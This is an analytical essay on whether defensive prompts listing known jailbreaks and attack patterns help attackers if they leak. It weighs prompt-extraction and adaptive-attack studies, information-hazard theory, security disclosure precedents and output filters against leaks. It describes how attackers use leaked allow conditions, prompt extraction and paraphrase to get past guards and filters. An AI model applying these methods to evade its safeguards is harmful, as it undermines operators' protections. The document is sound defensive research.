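Choi and colleagues exclude from their study of MEMBRANE an attacker who has both the memory and the guard's prompt. They say that stopping this attacker takes access control and monitoring, which are beyond the guard they study. The exclusion is reasonable for a guard that runs on the operator's own server and returns only a verdict, because an outsider would probably have to break in to get both. An operator who copied the same rules into a prompt that a public chatbot reads would have little justification for ignoring this attacker.

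Leaking both the memory and the guard's prompt is worse than leaking either alone. The memory contains the conditions for blocking and allowing requests, and the guard's prompt contains the rule for weighing them, under which a clear match with a safe condition outweighs other suspicious features. An attacker with only the memory can't be sure that meeting a safe condition is enough, while an attacker with only the prompt doesn't know what the conditions are.

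Choi and colleagues note that such an attacker could target the safe side directly. An allow condition shows the attacker what to put in a request. A block condition shows only what to leave out, and leaving it out may remove what made the attack work. Most of the countless other ways to write the request may also fail, for reasons the block conditions don't list.

A leaked allow condition helps attackers only if they can meet it and still get what they want. Suppose the refund bot pays without a return when the carrier's record shows that a parcel was damaged. A dishonest customer gains nothing from reading this, because they can't change the record. But if the bot pays whenever a customer says the item was a gift, they only have to say so. Zheng and colleagues give an example of this second kind, in which a model answers in detail once the user has established an educational context. They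 call extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack, but they didn't test how often such a request succeeds in the later stage.

MEMBRANE's example about weapons is safer because it allows a type of request rather than a type of excuse. Someone who asks for help brainstorming safety measures should get safety measures. The risk is that the guard misjudges a different request disguised as a request for safety measures.

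Choi and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the exact format of the cells and can write false ones directly into the memory. At a poisoning rate of 20%, false cells meant to get harmful requests allowed left attack success at 2.1%, the same as with a clean memory. This is weak evidence that the allow side is hard to exploit, because the system retrieved the false cells less than 7% of the time and its filter removed 44% of those it retrieved. An attacker who had read the memory would instead target genuine cells, which the system is built to retrieve when a request resembles them.

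*Persona Guardrail* (2026) comes closest to directly testing a leaked defense list. It describes a guard that makes a single decision to allow or block, using a list of allowed intents, or purposes for which people may use the system. The attacking models, which included Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, had several turns to get past the guard. Some knew its general design, some knew the exact model and the structure of its prompt, and some had the list word for word.

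The list helped the attackers most. Knowing which model the guard ran on didn't help an attacker who already knew there was a guard. Even with the list, the most capable attacker had more than 85% of its attacks blocked, and the guard blocked at least 90% in every other condition. Since fewer than 15% of that attacker's attacks succeeded with the list, its adversarial utility must have been below 15 points.

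This is decent evidence that the allow side is useful to an attacker, and that leaking it need not be a disaster. It doesn't show that the allow side is more useful than a list of attack patterns, because no attacker received such a list. *Persona Guardrail* also acknowledges that the attackers' safety training may have held them back. A person, or a model without that training, might have made better use of the same text.

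### Practice copies

Attackers can benefit from practicing on a prompt even if it contains no attack knowledge. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested a toy rule, a system prompt that forbids the model to output the word "purple". On Llama-2-chat, an open model, the rule held 86.3% of the time against machine-written suffixes that the attack software had tuned without the prompt, but almost never after the software retuned them with the prompt in place. On two other models, the rule was already useless against the original suffixes.

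*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) reported a much better result for the defender. It tested a defensive prompt that software had tuned against attacks, and gave the attacker full access to both the model and the prompt. The prompt cut a suffix attack's success rate from 92% to 23% on Vicuna-7B and from 36% to 12% on Llama-2-7B. By the arithmetic for premise 4, this prompt was worth having even if every attacker had a copy.

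The prompts differ in that one is a single plain sentence and the other was tuned to resist this sort of attack. But both experiments used small models that are now very old, and both gave the attacker the model's weights. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot can't tune a suffix that way. They can still practice by trial and error on a copy, which is slower, but neither experiment shows how much that would help.

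An attacker may not need a leaked prompt to build a practice target. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) trained substitutes for the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on those systems' responses, and reports that the substitutes closely matched the guardrails' rules. But this takes many queries to the real system, which the operator may notice. A leaked prompt would let the attacker skip much of that work, so its value depends partly on how closely the operator monitors queries.

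### Attackers who learn by trying

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to a defense get past prompt-based defenses nearly every time, mostly with the same kinds of attack that work when the defensive prompt is absent. So the 23% and 12% above look optimistic as a guide to other tuned prompts. The finding also weakens premise 3, because an attacker who succeeds that often by trial and error has little to gain from reading the prompt. But these attackers had large budgets and feedback on each attempt, unlike a cheat with one shop account.

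In the same study, Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a different kind of defense, MELON, helped an attacker. MELON protects an agent from prompt injection by running it twice, once on the user's request and once on a dummy task. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON flags the instructions as coming from the material the agent was reading. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this scheme and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

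Success rose by 19 points out of a possible 24, so the knowledge removed about four fifths of the remaining failures. MELON is probably an extreme case, since it relies on the attacker not knowing the dummy task. A list of attack patterns doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way, because the bot can still recognize a fake damage photograph after the cheat learns that it checks for one.

For lists, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked together to make Gemini 3.8 Flash call a tool unrelated to the user's request. They attempted this in 100 scenarios, with or without a prepared list of strategies. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 tries.

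| Attacking model | No list | Prepared list | No list at first, but adds what works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The list tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but had essentially no effect on the stronger one's, presumably because the stronger attacker could work out the same strategies on its own. Both did much better when they kept notes on what had worked in earlier scenarios, so fresh experience with the target helped more than a ready-made list, perhaps because the list came from attacks on an older Gemini model.

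A leaked defense memory would resemble the prepared list in that Hu and Hooi's rules also come from attacks that once worked. But Kurakin and colleagues gave the attackers examples of successful attacks along with the descriptions, and the target had no matching list of attacks to refuse. Both differences should make their list more useful than a leaked defense would be against the system it came from. The comparison is closer against another system with no such defense. The 18-point gain for the weaker attacker is therefore some reason to take the lamp photograph seriously, at least where the reader is a novice.

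### The missing experiment

Adversarial utility compares two success rates that tend to appear in different papers. Researchers who propose a defense usually test it against attackers who don't know about it. Choi and colleagues, for example, prepared their jailbreaks against a chatbot with no guard and then used the same jailbreaks on every defense. This made the comparison fair, but no attacker adapted to MEMBRANE.

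In *AlcaTRAz* (2026), Reš, Kaška and colleagues disrupt jailbreaks by inserting punctuation into the user's message according to a learned rule. They distinguish attackers who don't know that a defense exists, those who know that it exists, and those who know the exact rule. They test only attackers who don't know about the defense, claim no robustness against those who know the rule, and describe this omission as common in work on prompt-level defenses. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which studies attacks on models that grade other models' answers, also leaves attackers who know the system prompt or filtering rules to future work.

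Researchers who set out to break defenses follow the normal practice in computer security and assume that the attacker knows the design, because a good defense should work even against people who understand it. This is a sensible way to test a defense, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge helped the attacker unless the same attacker also tries without it. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison for MELON.

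An experiment on leaked attack lists would give the same attackers the same number of tries, with and without the list. Each attacker should be free to write attacks as they like, so that the researchers don't change the wording for only one group. Two further groups would make the result much easier to interpret:

- **Attackers with an unrelated prompt of the same length.** If they gain as much as attackers with the list, the text works as camouflage and its contents don't matter.
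- **Attackers with a short summary of well-known public jailbreaks.** Premise 3 concerns help beyond what an attacker could easily find, so the fair test is whether the leaked list beats this summary.

The list would have to include some patterns from an operator's private records. A list of published attacks would probably help attackers little more than the public summary does, and that result would not show that an operator can safely leak a list containing something new. The researchers could also give some attackers the allow conditions, to check whether these are the most useful part.

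Every group should attack three systems: the one the list came from, the same system without its defensive prompt, and another operator's system that has never been given the list. The first gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the second gives $a_0$, which would settle most of premise 4 for the first system's operator. The third would show whether attacks learned from the list work elsewhere, as the lamp photograph might.

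Researchers should report the share of attacks that have succeeded after each attempt, not only after the last one. If they allow hundreds of attempts and report only the final result, they might conclude that a leak is harmless when it would help an attacker a great deal on the first try, as the example of the ten refund tricks suggests.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. In the invented figures for the refund bot, reading the paragraph raised cheats' success from 10% to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 290 independent attempts in each group. A test with 100 scenarios would often miss it.

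The results would also depend on who the attackers are. Models that refuse to attack would make the list look less useful than it is, and people may be better than models at exploiting it. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Novices and experts should also get separate results, since Kurakin and colleagues' figures suggest that an average over both would not describe either group.

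## Is a list of attacks an information hazard?

A list of attacks meets the usual definition of an information hazard, even if every item on it is already public. Much ordinary security advice also meets that definition, so an operator can't use it alone to decide whether to write the list. A leak does the most damage when the listed attacks still work on other systems and the operators of those systems don't hear about the leak. In that case, the list can do more harm than good overall, even if it benefits the operator who wrote it.

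### Bostrom's typology

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and a list of jailbreaks can contain four of those forms.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The equivalent here is a complete attack prompt that a reader can paste into another chatbot, like those in Safety Context Retrieval's pool.

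An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates risk even without specific details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The rules stored in Hu and Hooi's memory system are idea hazards because they describe the form of an attack without quoting one.

An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already known. If an operator's prompt names eight of the hundreds of jailbreak methods that researchers have published, anyone who reads the prompt learns which eight the operator takes seriously.

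The *template hazard* fits least well. Bostrom means examples that people imitate, sometimes without noticing, such as a bad role model. An example attack could spread this way if a reader copied its tone and pacing for a new subject without understanding why they work. Jailbreak researchers use "template" for a prompt with a blank for the harmful request, but such a prompt is specific text, so in Bostrom's terms it is a data hazard.

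Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effect. A leaked attack list is mainly an *enemy hazard*, in which information makes an opponent stronger. He points out that defenders can create this hazard through their own work, as when spies steal the results of military research. A defense memory can create a similar hazard on a small scale. Attackers invent the attacks, but the memory turns each successful one into a short, reusable description that other attackers could read.

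Bostrom does not try to estimate how serious these hazards are or to weigh them against the benefits of spreading information. Classifying a defensive prompt as one of these hazards therefore leaves both questions open.

### What a collection adds to public items

Bostrom thinks repeating public information can do harm, because an adversary must search a huge number of options for the best ones, and anyone who points those out shortens the search. By his reasoning, the obvious defense of an attack list, that attackers can already find everything on it, is not enough to show that the list is harmless.

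A small calculation shows how much shorter the search could be. If $K$ out of $N$ methods work and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes on average after

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

tries. Suppose a public collection has 1,000 methods, of which 20 still work on a given chatbot. The attacker needs about 48 tries. If a leaked list has 24 methods and 12 of them work on that chatbot, the attacker needs about two.

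Real attackers don't search at random. Online communities already share the prompts that work and forget the rest, which makes much of this selection public too. An attacker with software can also make 48 attempts in minutes. Selection therefore matters most to someone who has little experience and can't make many attempts before the operator notices.

A list can also be more current than public sources. Jailbreaks go out of date as developers train models to resist them, so a collection from 2023 is now mostly of historical interest. A prompt that an operator never revises also goes out of date, but a defense memory that adds a rule after each successful attack stays current.

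The same memory is also proof that its attacks worked. Bostrom notes that just showing something is possible can encourage others to try it and make them more likely to succeed. This proof is out of date for the system that wrote the rule, because that system now refuses the attack. It is more useful against other chatbots, especially those built on the same model, so the hazard a collection adds is mainly to systems other than the one it protects.

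Attackers who use AI may need very little detail. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a software flaw before the public patch was available, starting from only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. If jailbreaks work the same way, a vague entry could help such an attacker almost as much as a detailed one. But a capable AI attacker often doesn't need a hint, and Kurakin and colleagues' stronger attacking model gained almost nothing from a prepared list.

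Trying to hide a list can also add to the hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, if an operator writes "never reveal the following paragraph" above a list of attacks, anyone who extracts the prompt will know which paragraph to read first.

### The case for openness

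Computer security experts have long distrusted systems that rely on hiding how they work. Kerckhoffs's principle, from a nineteenth-century essay on military ciphers, is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The legal scholar Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the modern example of RSA, an encryption method whose workings are entirely public. Each user keeps only a private key secret, and cryptographers trust the method because it has survived years of open attack.

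By this standard, a defensive prompt that works only while it stays secret is a poor defense. OWASP applies the same reasoning when it advises assuming that outsiders will discover hidden context.

The principle is a good test of the operator's own system, but it applies poorly to the list itself, because no part of the list can be replaced after a leak the way a stolen key can. A leaked list can also hurt other operators, because an attack described in one chatbot's prompt may well work on another. Publishing how one cipher works, by contrast, doesn't usually help anyone break a different one.

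Swire explains in more detail when secrecy helps. His main example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but not one who already knows where it is, or friends that person has warned. The value of hiding a defense therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and tell one another what they learned.

All of these conditions favor openness for a public chatbot. An attempt takes almost no effort, the attacker can see whether the bot refused, and jailbreakers share their results. Writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire argued that in networked settings such factors "tilt heavily toward openness".

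Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a burglar can walk past a hidden camera without learning anything, whereas falling into a pit shows him where it is. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes this part of the model as a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and gives surveillance as a case where secrecy helps the defender a great deal.

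Chatbots can have both kinds of defense. A rule that makes the refund bot decline a claim works like the pit, because the customer sees the refusal. A rule that quietly marks an account for a fraud team to review later works like the camera. The shop loses more if the second kind leaks, so it has a stronger reason to keep that rule out of the bot's prompt, and the bot can work without information about which accounts the fraud team is watching.

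Swire developed the model further in a 2004 article. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of that article, he considers separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four situations:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
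| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A list of famous jailbreaks belongs in the top row. A list of unpublished attacks probably belongs under information sharing, because other operators could use it to protect their own chatbots, and attackers could use it against chatbots not yet protected from those attacks.

The argument for openness depends on defenders reading what attackers read, but a leak often reaches only the attacker. If a cheat extracts the refund bot's paragraph and keeps it private, other shops learn nothing, so the leak helps only the attacker, as in Swire's military case. The argument is therefore much stronger for publishing attack patterns, or passing them to other operators, than for leaving them where an attacker can quietly collect them. When someone like Pliny posts the extracted text publicly, other operators can benefit from it if they notice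 it.

### The case for restraint

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the case for openness from computer security without checking whether it applies to AI. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay cited the way security researchers disclose software flaws.

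Shevlane and Dafoe think that disclosure works well for software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy gives little protection.

AI misuse often has no fix comparable to a software patch. In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognizing people by their voices, which is useful and can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

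Their examples mostly concern people using AI against society, whereas a jailbreak is an attack on the AI itself. Jailbreaks fall between their two categories. A company that hosts a chatbot can change it for every user at once, which is even easier than distributing a software patch. But the change rarely fixes the problem completely, because someone may reword the attack, and a rule broad enough to catch every rewording will also block harmless requests. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

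Shevlane and Dafoe also describe how an attacker can use defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detection system, to avoid detection. They argue that disclosure most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Kurakin and colleagues' weaker attacking model, whose success rate tripled when it was given a list of attacks, seems to be in this zone, and their stronger one seems to be above it.

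A defender of openness can reply that jailbreakers are unusually good at discovering and sharing attacks, so few of them gain anything from a leak. In response to this type of argument, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest considering all potential wrongdoers and not only the most capable, since there are usually many more people with modest skills. They also suggest that researchers ignore the claim that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

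That second answer applies quite well to operators. One shop's list adds almost nothing to what attackers can already find. But if ten thousand shops each put their newest attack patterns in a prompt that leaks, attackers get something close to a continuously updated list of what works, even though no single shop has been reckless.

Keeping attack patterns secret also has drawbacks, because each operator then has to suffer an attack before it can defend against that kind, and outside researchers can't check whether the defenses work.

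### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives approved security companies something much like a private list of attacks written for defenders. The companies receive details of software flaws before Microsoft releases its monthly fixes, so that they can protect their customers as soon as the fixes arrive. According to iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code*, they get an explanation of the flaw, the steps that trigger it, advice on detecting it, and a proof-of-concept file that demonstrates the attack.

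In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, it learned of public code that could disable unpatched machines. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match details the company had given its partners. iTnews reports that Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, from the partner program for breaking its nondisclosure agreement.

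In July 2025, attackers broke into organizations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The think tank FDD (2025) dates the first attacks to July 7. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from its early-warning program had given the attackers a head start. In August, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft had limited access to the program for companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. The restriction doesn't prove that a company in the program leaked the SharePoint details.

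Microsoft kept the program open after both episodes. According to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025), the affected companies now receive general written descriptions instead of demonstration code. In Bostrom's terms, Microsoft replaced a data hazard with an idea hazard. A stored attack prompt differs from one of Hu and Hooi's rules in the same way.

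The comparison with a chatbot fails because the information reaches different people. Microsoft knows its partners, has contracts with them, and can expel one that leaks, while a public chatbot is open to anyone who visits the page. Microsoft couldn't keep details secret even among companies that had signed an agreement, so an operator has little hope of keeping a prompt secret from the public.

Microsoft's secrets are also easier to keep because it has to protect them only until customers install the patch, which may take only a few days. An operator has no similar date after which a leaked jailbreak list becomes harmless.

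### Exploits from patches

A fix can reveal the attack it prevents. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this with five Microsoft programs. Their software compared each program before and after a patch and looked for a new check, such as a test that a number isn't too large. It then calculated an input that would fail the check and confirmed that this input caused trouble in the old version. This usually took a few minutes, and less than 30 seconds in the fastest case. In one study at the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the Windows computers to even check for a new patch.

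Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the paper by Brumley and colleagues overstated its result. They used "exploit" to mean an input that triggers the flaw, and an attacker needs many more steps to turn such an input into a working attack.

AI has largely made this objection obsolete. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, on fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases. With about $1,000 of computing, it could build a web page that reads a visitor's files and steals saved passwords as soon as the page loads. In November, Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reported a similar finding from Google, again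 without human involvement.

Many users remain exposed for days after a patch comes out. Microsoft reports in *Vulnerability shielding*, its announcement of a product for this period, that 38% of critical exposures from its monthly patches remain open for more than five days.

A new rule in a defensive prompt is like the check that a software patch adds, because anyone who reads it learns which input used to cause trouble. Attacks based on a patch fail on updated machines but work on the rest, and the lamp photograph might similarly fail at one shop and work at another. Patches are therefore the best precedent for worrying about harm elsewhere.

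A software check is precise enough for a program to calculate an input that fails it. A sentence about nested role-play, by contrast, leaves the attacker a lot of work, and even a well-written attempt may not succeed on a different model.

An attack list looks worse than a software patch in another respect. A software company has to accept some disclosure because it can't protect its customers without sending them the patch. An operator's rule protects only the operator's own system, so nobody else needs a copy. Updates also reduce the number of unpatched computers over time, but other companies' chatbots have no update channel that would bring them the operator's new rule.

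### Published detection rules

Some defenders publish attack descriptions on purpose. Snort, a widely used open-source program, checks network traffic against rules that describe signs of an attack, and anyone can download a large set of these rules. Attackers can read the rules and test their methods against them before approaching a real target.

Swire's distinction between the pit and the camera seems to favor keeping these rules secret, since detection is a form of surveillance. He argues that the move from physical to computer security changes surveillance far less than it changes other defenses. He doubts that security alone could justify openness about Carnivore, an email surveillance system.

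Publishing rules makes more sense given that most cover attacks on flaws the software's maker has already fixed. Such a rule gives attackers little that the patch hadn't. The rules also have to reach thousands of separate networks, which is too many for them to stay secret. Swire makes the same point about patches for mass-market software. An organization can still add private rules of its own.

If a network rule misses an attack, a patched server may still be safe. Jailbreaks often have no equivalent patch, so if a defensive prompt misses one, the model's own training may be the only defense left. Defensive prompts are also easier to get around, because a jailbreaker can rewrite a story in many ways, while many network attacks must contain particular data to trigger the flaw.

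Published rules are a reasonable precedent for listing well-known jailbreaks in a prompt, but a weak one for listing an attack that other chatbots can't yet resist.

### MLCommons's release criteria

The most relevant recent policy comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with public weights. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11% for plain harmful requests to 19% when a jailbreak disguised them.

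To decide what to publish, they considered how severe a weakness is, whether an attack transfers to other systems, whether attackers can use it at scale, whether developers can patch the weakness, and what the consequences might be. They also distinguished information that only documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

MLCommons publishes its categories of attack, its scoring rules, the error rates of its automated judge, and an overall result for each model. It withholds the attack prompts, the code that generates them, and the names of the attacks within each category. Authorized auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions.

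All the attacks come from existing papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so MLCommons is withholding a selection of mostly public items. This gives some support to the idea that selection is a hazard in itself. However, MLCommons also wants secrecy because developers could train their models on the test questions and score well without making them safer. It's unclear from the policy how much MLCommons would withhold if misuse were its only concern.

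Even this cautious policy carries some attention hazard. The results show that role-play attacks and attacks that wrap a request in a fixed format were among the most effective, which gives an attacker an idea of where to start. MLCommons evidently considers this risk worth taking to tell developers where their models are weak. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, goes much further and requires researchers who submit an attack to release the prompts.

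Because nobody can take back published results, Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible. They also judged material by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. They scrutinized information about indiscriminate weapons especially closely, since a lack of specialized knowledge helps hold attackers back. Secrecy wasn't always safer, though. Child-safety experts advised that publishing individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to it, and MLCommons plans to do so once it can give margins of error.

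The refund bot's lamp photograph does badly on some of these criteria, because the trick transfers easily to other shops and is easy to repeat. But the worst realistic outcome is some undeserved refunds, and a shop can defend itself by asking for the broken item back. A jailbreak that extracts weapons advice from many models would be just as easy to repeat and far more serious. An operator applying the criteria would worry little about describing the lamp trick in a prompt but would be very careful about describing the jailbreak, even if both descriptions were the same length and equally likely to leak.

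### Who pays for a leak?

The arithmetic for premise 4 left out harm to other systems. Adding it requires four more quantities: the number of attempts on the operator's own system, $N$; the number of attempts elsewhere, $M$; the probability that the list leaks, $p$; and the rise in success elsewhere if it does, $d$. With $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ as before, the expected number of successful attacks that the list prevents overall is

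$$N(a_0-a_1)-p\,[\,N(a_2-a_1)+M d\,]$$

In another example with invented figures, attackers make 10,000 attempts on the operator's system, and the list cuts their success rate from 20% to 5%, which prevents 1,500 successful attacks. The list leaks with probability 0.9. A leak raises the success rate on this system from 5% to 12%, allowing 700 more successes, and affects another 50,000 attempts on other systems. The table compares a 0.5-percentage-point rise in the success rate on those systems with a 2-point rise.

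| | Rise of 0.5 points elsewhere | Rise of 2 points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented here before any leak | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Expected cost here | 630 | 630 |
| Expected cost elsewhere | 225 | 900 |
| Total expected cost | 855 | 1,530 |
| Net successes prevented | 645 | −30 |

The list is clearly worth having at 0.5 points, but does slightly more harm than good at 2 points. It breaks even at about 1.9 points.

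The operator's own result is the same in both columns. It prevents 1,500 successful attacks and expects a leak to undo 630 of those, for a net gain of 870. An operator who considers only its own system would therefore always write the list. Economists would call the harm to other systems an externality, like smoke from a factory, and operators have little reason to measure it.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment on adversarial utility that would measure that harm for a leaked attack list, but a rise of 2 points is not absurd. The weaker attacker in Kurakin and colleagues' tests gained 18 points from a prepared list. If a tenth of the attempts elsewhere came from attackers who gained that much, and nobody else gained anything, the average rise would be 1.8 points, just short of break-even. This estimate is probably too high for most leaks, because the prepared list included examples of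 successful attacks and few novices will see a small operator's prompt.

The calculation also counts every successful attack as equally harmful. If successes elsewhere did four times as much harm as successes on the operator's system, a rise of 0.5 points would be enough for the list to do net harm. The difference could be that large if the list came from a shop's bot and the attacks also worked on a general assistant with some knowledge of dangerous chemistry. MLCommons's practice of judging by the worst realistic harm guards against this error, although always assuming the worst would keep an operator from writing anything down.

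Timing could change the result in either direction. The figures assume that the list leaks before the first attempt. If it leaked halfway through the attempts, the expected harm from a leak would halve, and the list would be worth having in both cases. But after the operator retires the bot, the list no longer protects anyone, and a leaked copy may still help attackers for as long as the attacks work somewhere.

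Finally, the table compares the list with having no defense, which is seldom the only alternative. In the case with a rise of 0.5 points, the list prevents 645 successes after allowing for leaks. A defense that gave attackers nothing to read would prevent more if it held the success rate on the operator's system below about 13.5%, even though the list holds it to 5% when attackers haven't read it.

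## Can the defensive text be written or hidden so that a leak costs little?

Careful wording can make a leak much less useful to an attacker, and it takes the operator almost no effort. The safest wording describes the outcome to prevent and leaves out the trick that leads to it, though this probably weakens protection against jailbreaks. Operators can also try to hide the text. Filters on the bot's replies stop exact copying but often miss a paraphrase, and a paraphrased list of attacks is enough for an attacker. Replacing the words with learned numbers hides them well, but most customers of commercial models can't do this, and nobody seems to have tested it on a list of attacks. A developer can also train the model so that it needs no list, but updates then take much longer.

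So far, few operators have much to hide in their prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. On each platform, at least 81% of the applications leaked their prompts, but only 0.8% of the leaked prompts contained sensitive internal instructions. Most of these came from one platform, where they included rules against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

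### One warning at three levels of detail

The shop could write the refund bot's warning about borrowed photographs in any of these ways:

| Level | Wording | What it can stop | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A customer claimed for a broken lamp using a photo from another buyer's review. Refuse claims with this photo. | The same photo, and perhaps close copies | A complete trick, including where to find a photo |
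| Pattern | Some customers send a photo of someone else's broken item. Pass these claims to a person. | Any borrowed photo | The idea of borrowing a photo |
| Outcome | Never refund a damaged item without good evidence that this customer's own item is damaged. | Borrowed, edited and generated photos, if the bot notices them | That the shop wants evidence |

A past case protects least and reveals most. A pattern protects better because, like Hu and Hooi's rules, it describes the attack's disguise and leaves out the harmful subject. In the MEMBRANE tests, descriptions of attacks also helped the guard far more than past cases did.

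An outcome rule names the harm without describing the disguise, so in principle it covers every disguise, including new ones. But the model still has to recognize the harmful request, and the disguise is designed to prevent that. This is probably one reason general reminders helped small models so little in some tests.

An operator can partly make up for this by telling the model how to check for the outcome. The refund bot's rule could require a photo of the item beside its packing slip. A cheat who reads this rule learns what to fake, so a check that is hard to fake, such as inspecting the returned item, is better. For harmful text, the operator could tell the model to work out what the finished answer would enable someone to do, whatever story surrounds the request. That instruction contains no attack knowledge, but following it takes judgment, so it should suit a strong model better than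 a small one.

Nobody seems to have compared all three levels using the same model and the same attacks, so it's unclear how much protection the outcome level loses. If an attack keeps getting past an outcome rule, the operator may need to name the pattern, but can still leave out details that the bot doesn't use. For example, a note that the photograph trick worked twice in March doesn't help the bot refuse, but a cheat who reads it learns that the trick works.

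Wording also affects how readily the text leaks. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, having a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt once before deployment reduced leakage. They also found that adding one word to the attacker's request could substantially change the success rate. An operator who rewrites a prompt should therefore test it against many phrasings of that request.

### Filters on the bot's replies

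A model may recite its defensive prompt even when nobody asks for it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) describes tests of a jailbreak that places hundreds of examples before the real request. A system prompt added after the examples was the best defense, but models commonly leaked it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B repeated the prompt before continuing its answer, apparently as a reminder of the goal. The paper suggests steering the model's internal activity instead of adding text where such a leak would matter.

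A simple filter can catch a recital like this by blocking any reply that shares a run of five words with the prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this defense in their early study, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, and concluded that it doesn't stop extraction in general. The filter can't detect text that matches the prompt only in meaning, which *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) also counts as a leak.

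Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) measured in *ProxyPrompt* how much the five-word filter misses. They sent 193 published extraction requests to three open models running 88 prompts, and counted a leak if the attacker recovered the meaning of even one sentence. The filter protected 73% of the prompts on a 3.8-billion-parameter model, 41% on an 8-billion-parameter model and 15% on a 70-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to larger models being better at following requests to disguise their output. If so, the filter should do even worse on the far more capable models of late 2026.

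The filter also blocked many legitimate answers. On school arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter model kept only 5% of its normal accuracy and the largest model kept 38%. The prompts for this task contained worked examples, so correct answers probably reused their phrases. A refund bot could have the same problem. If its prompt warns about parcels that the carrier has a signature for, the filter would block the bot from truthfully telling a customer "the carrier has a signature for your parcel".

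*PromptKeeper* (2024) describes another filter, which can catch leaks that share no phrases with the prompt, including those in answers to harmless questions. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each reply and compares it with the usual range for ordinary replies. If the probability falls outside that range, the model answers again from a dummy prompt.

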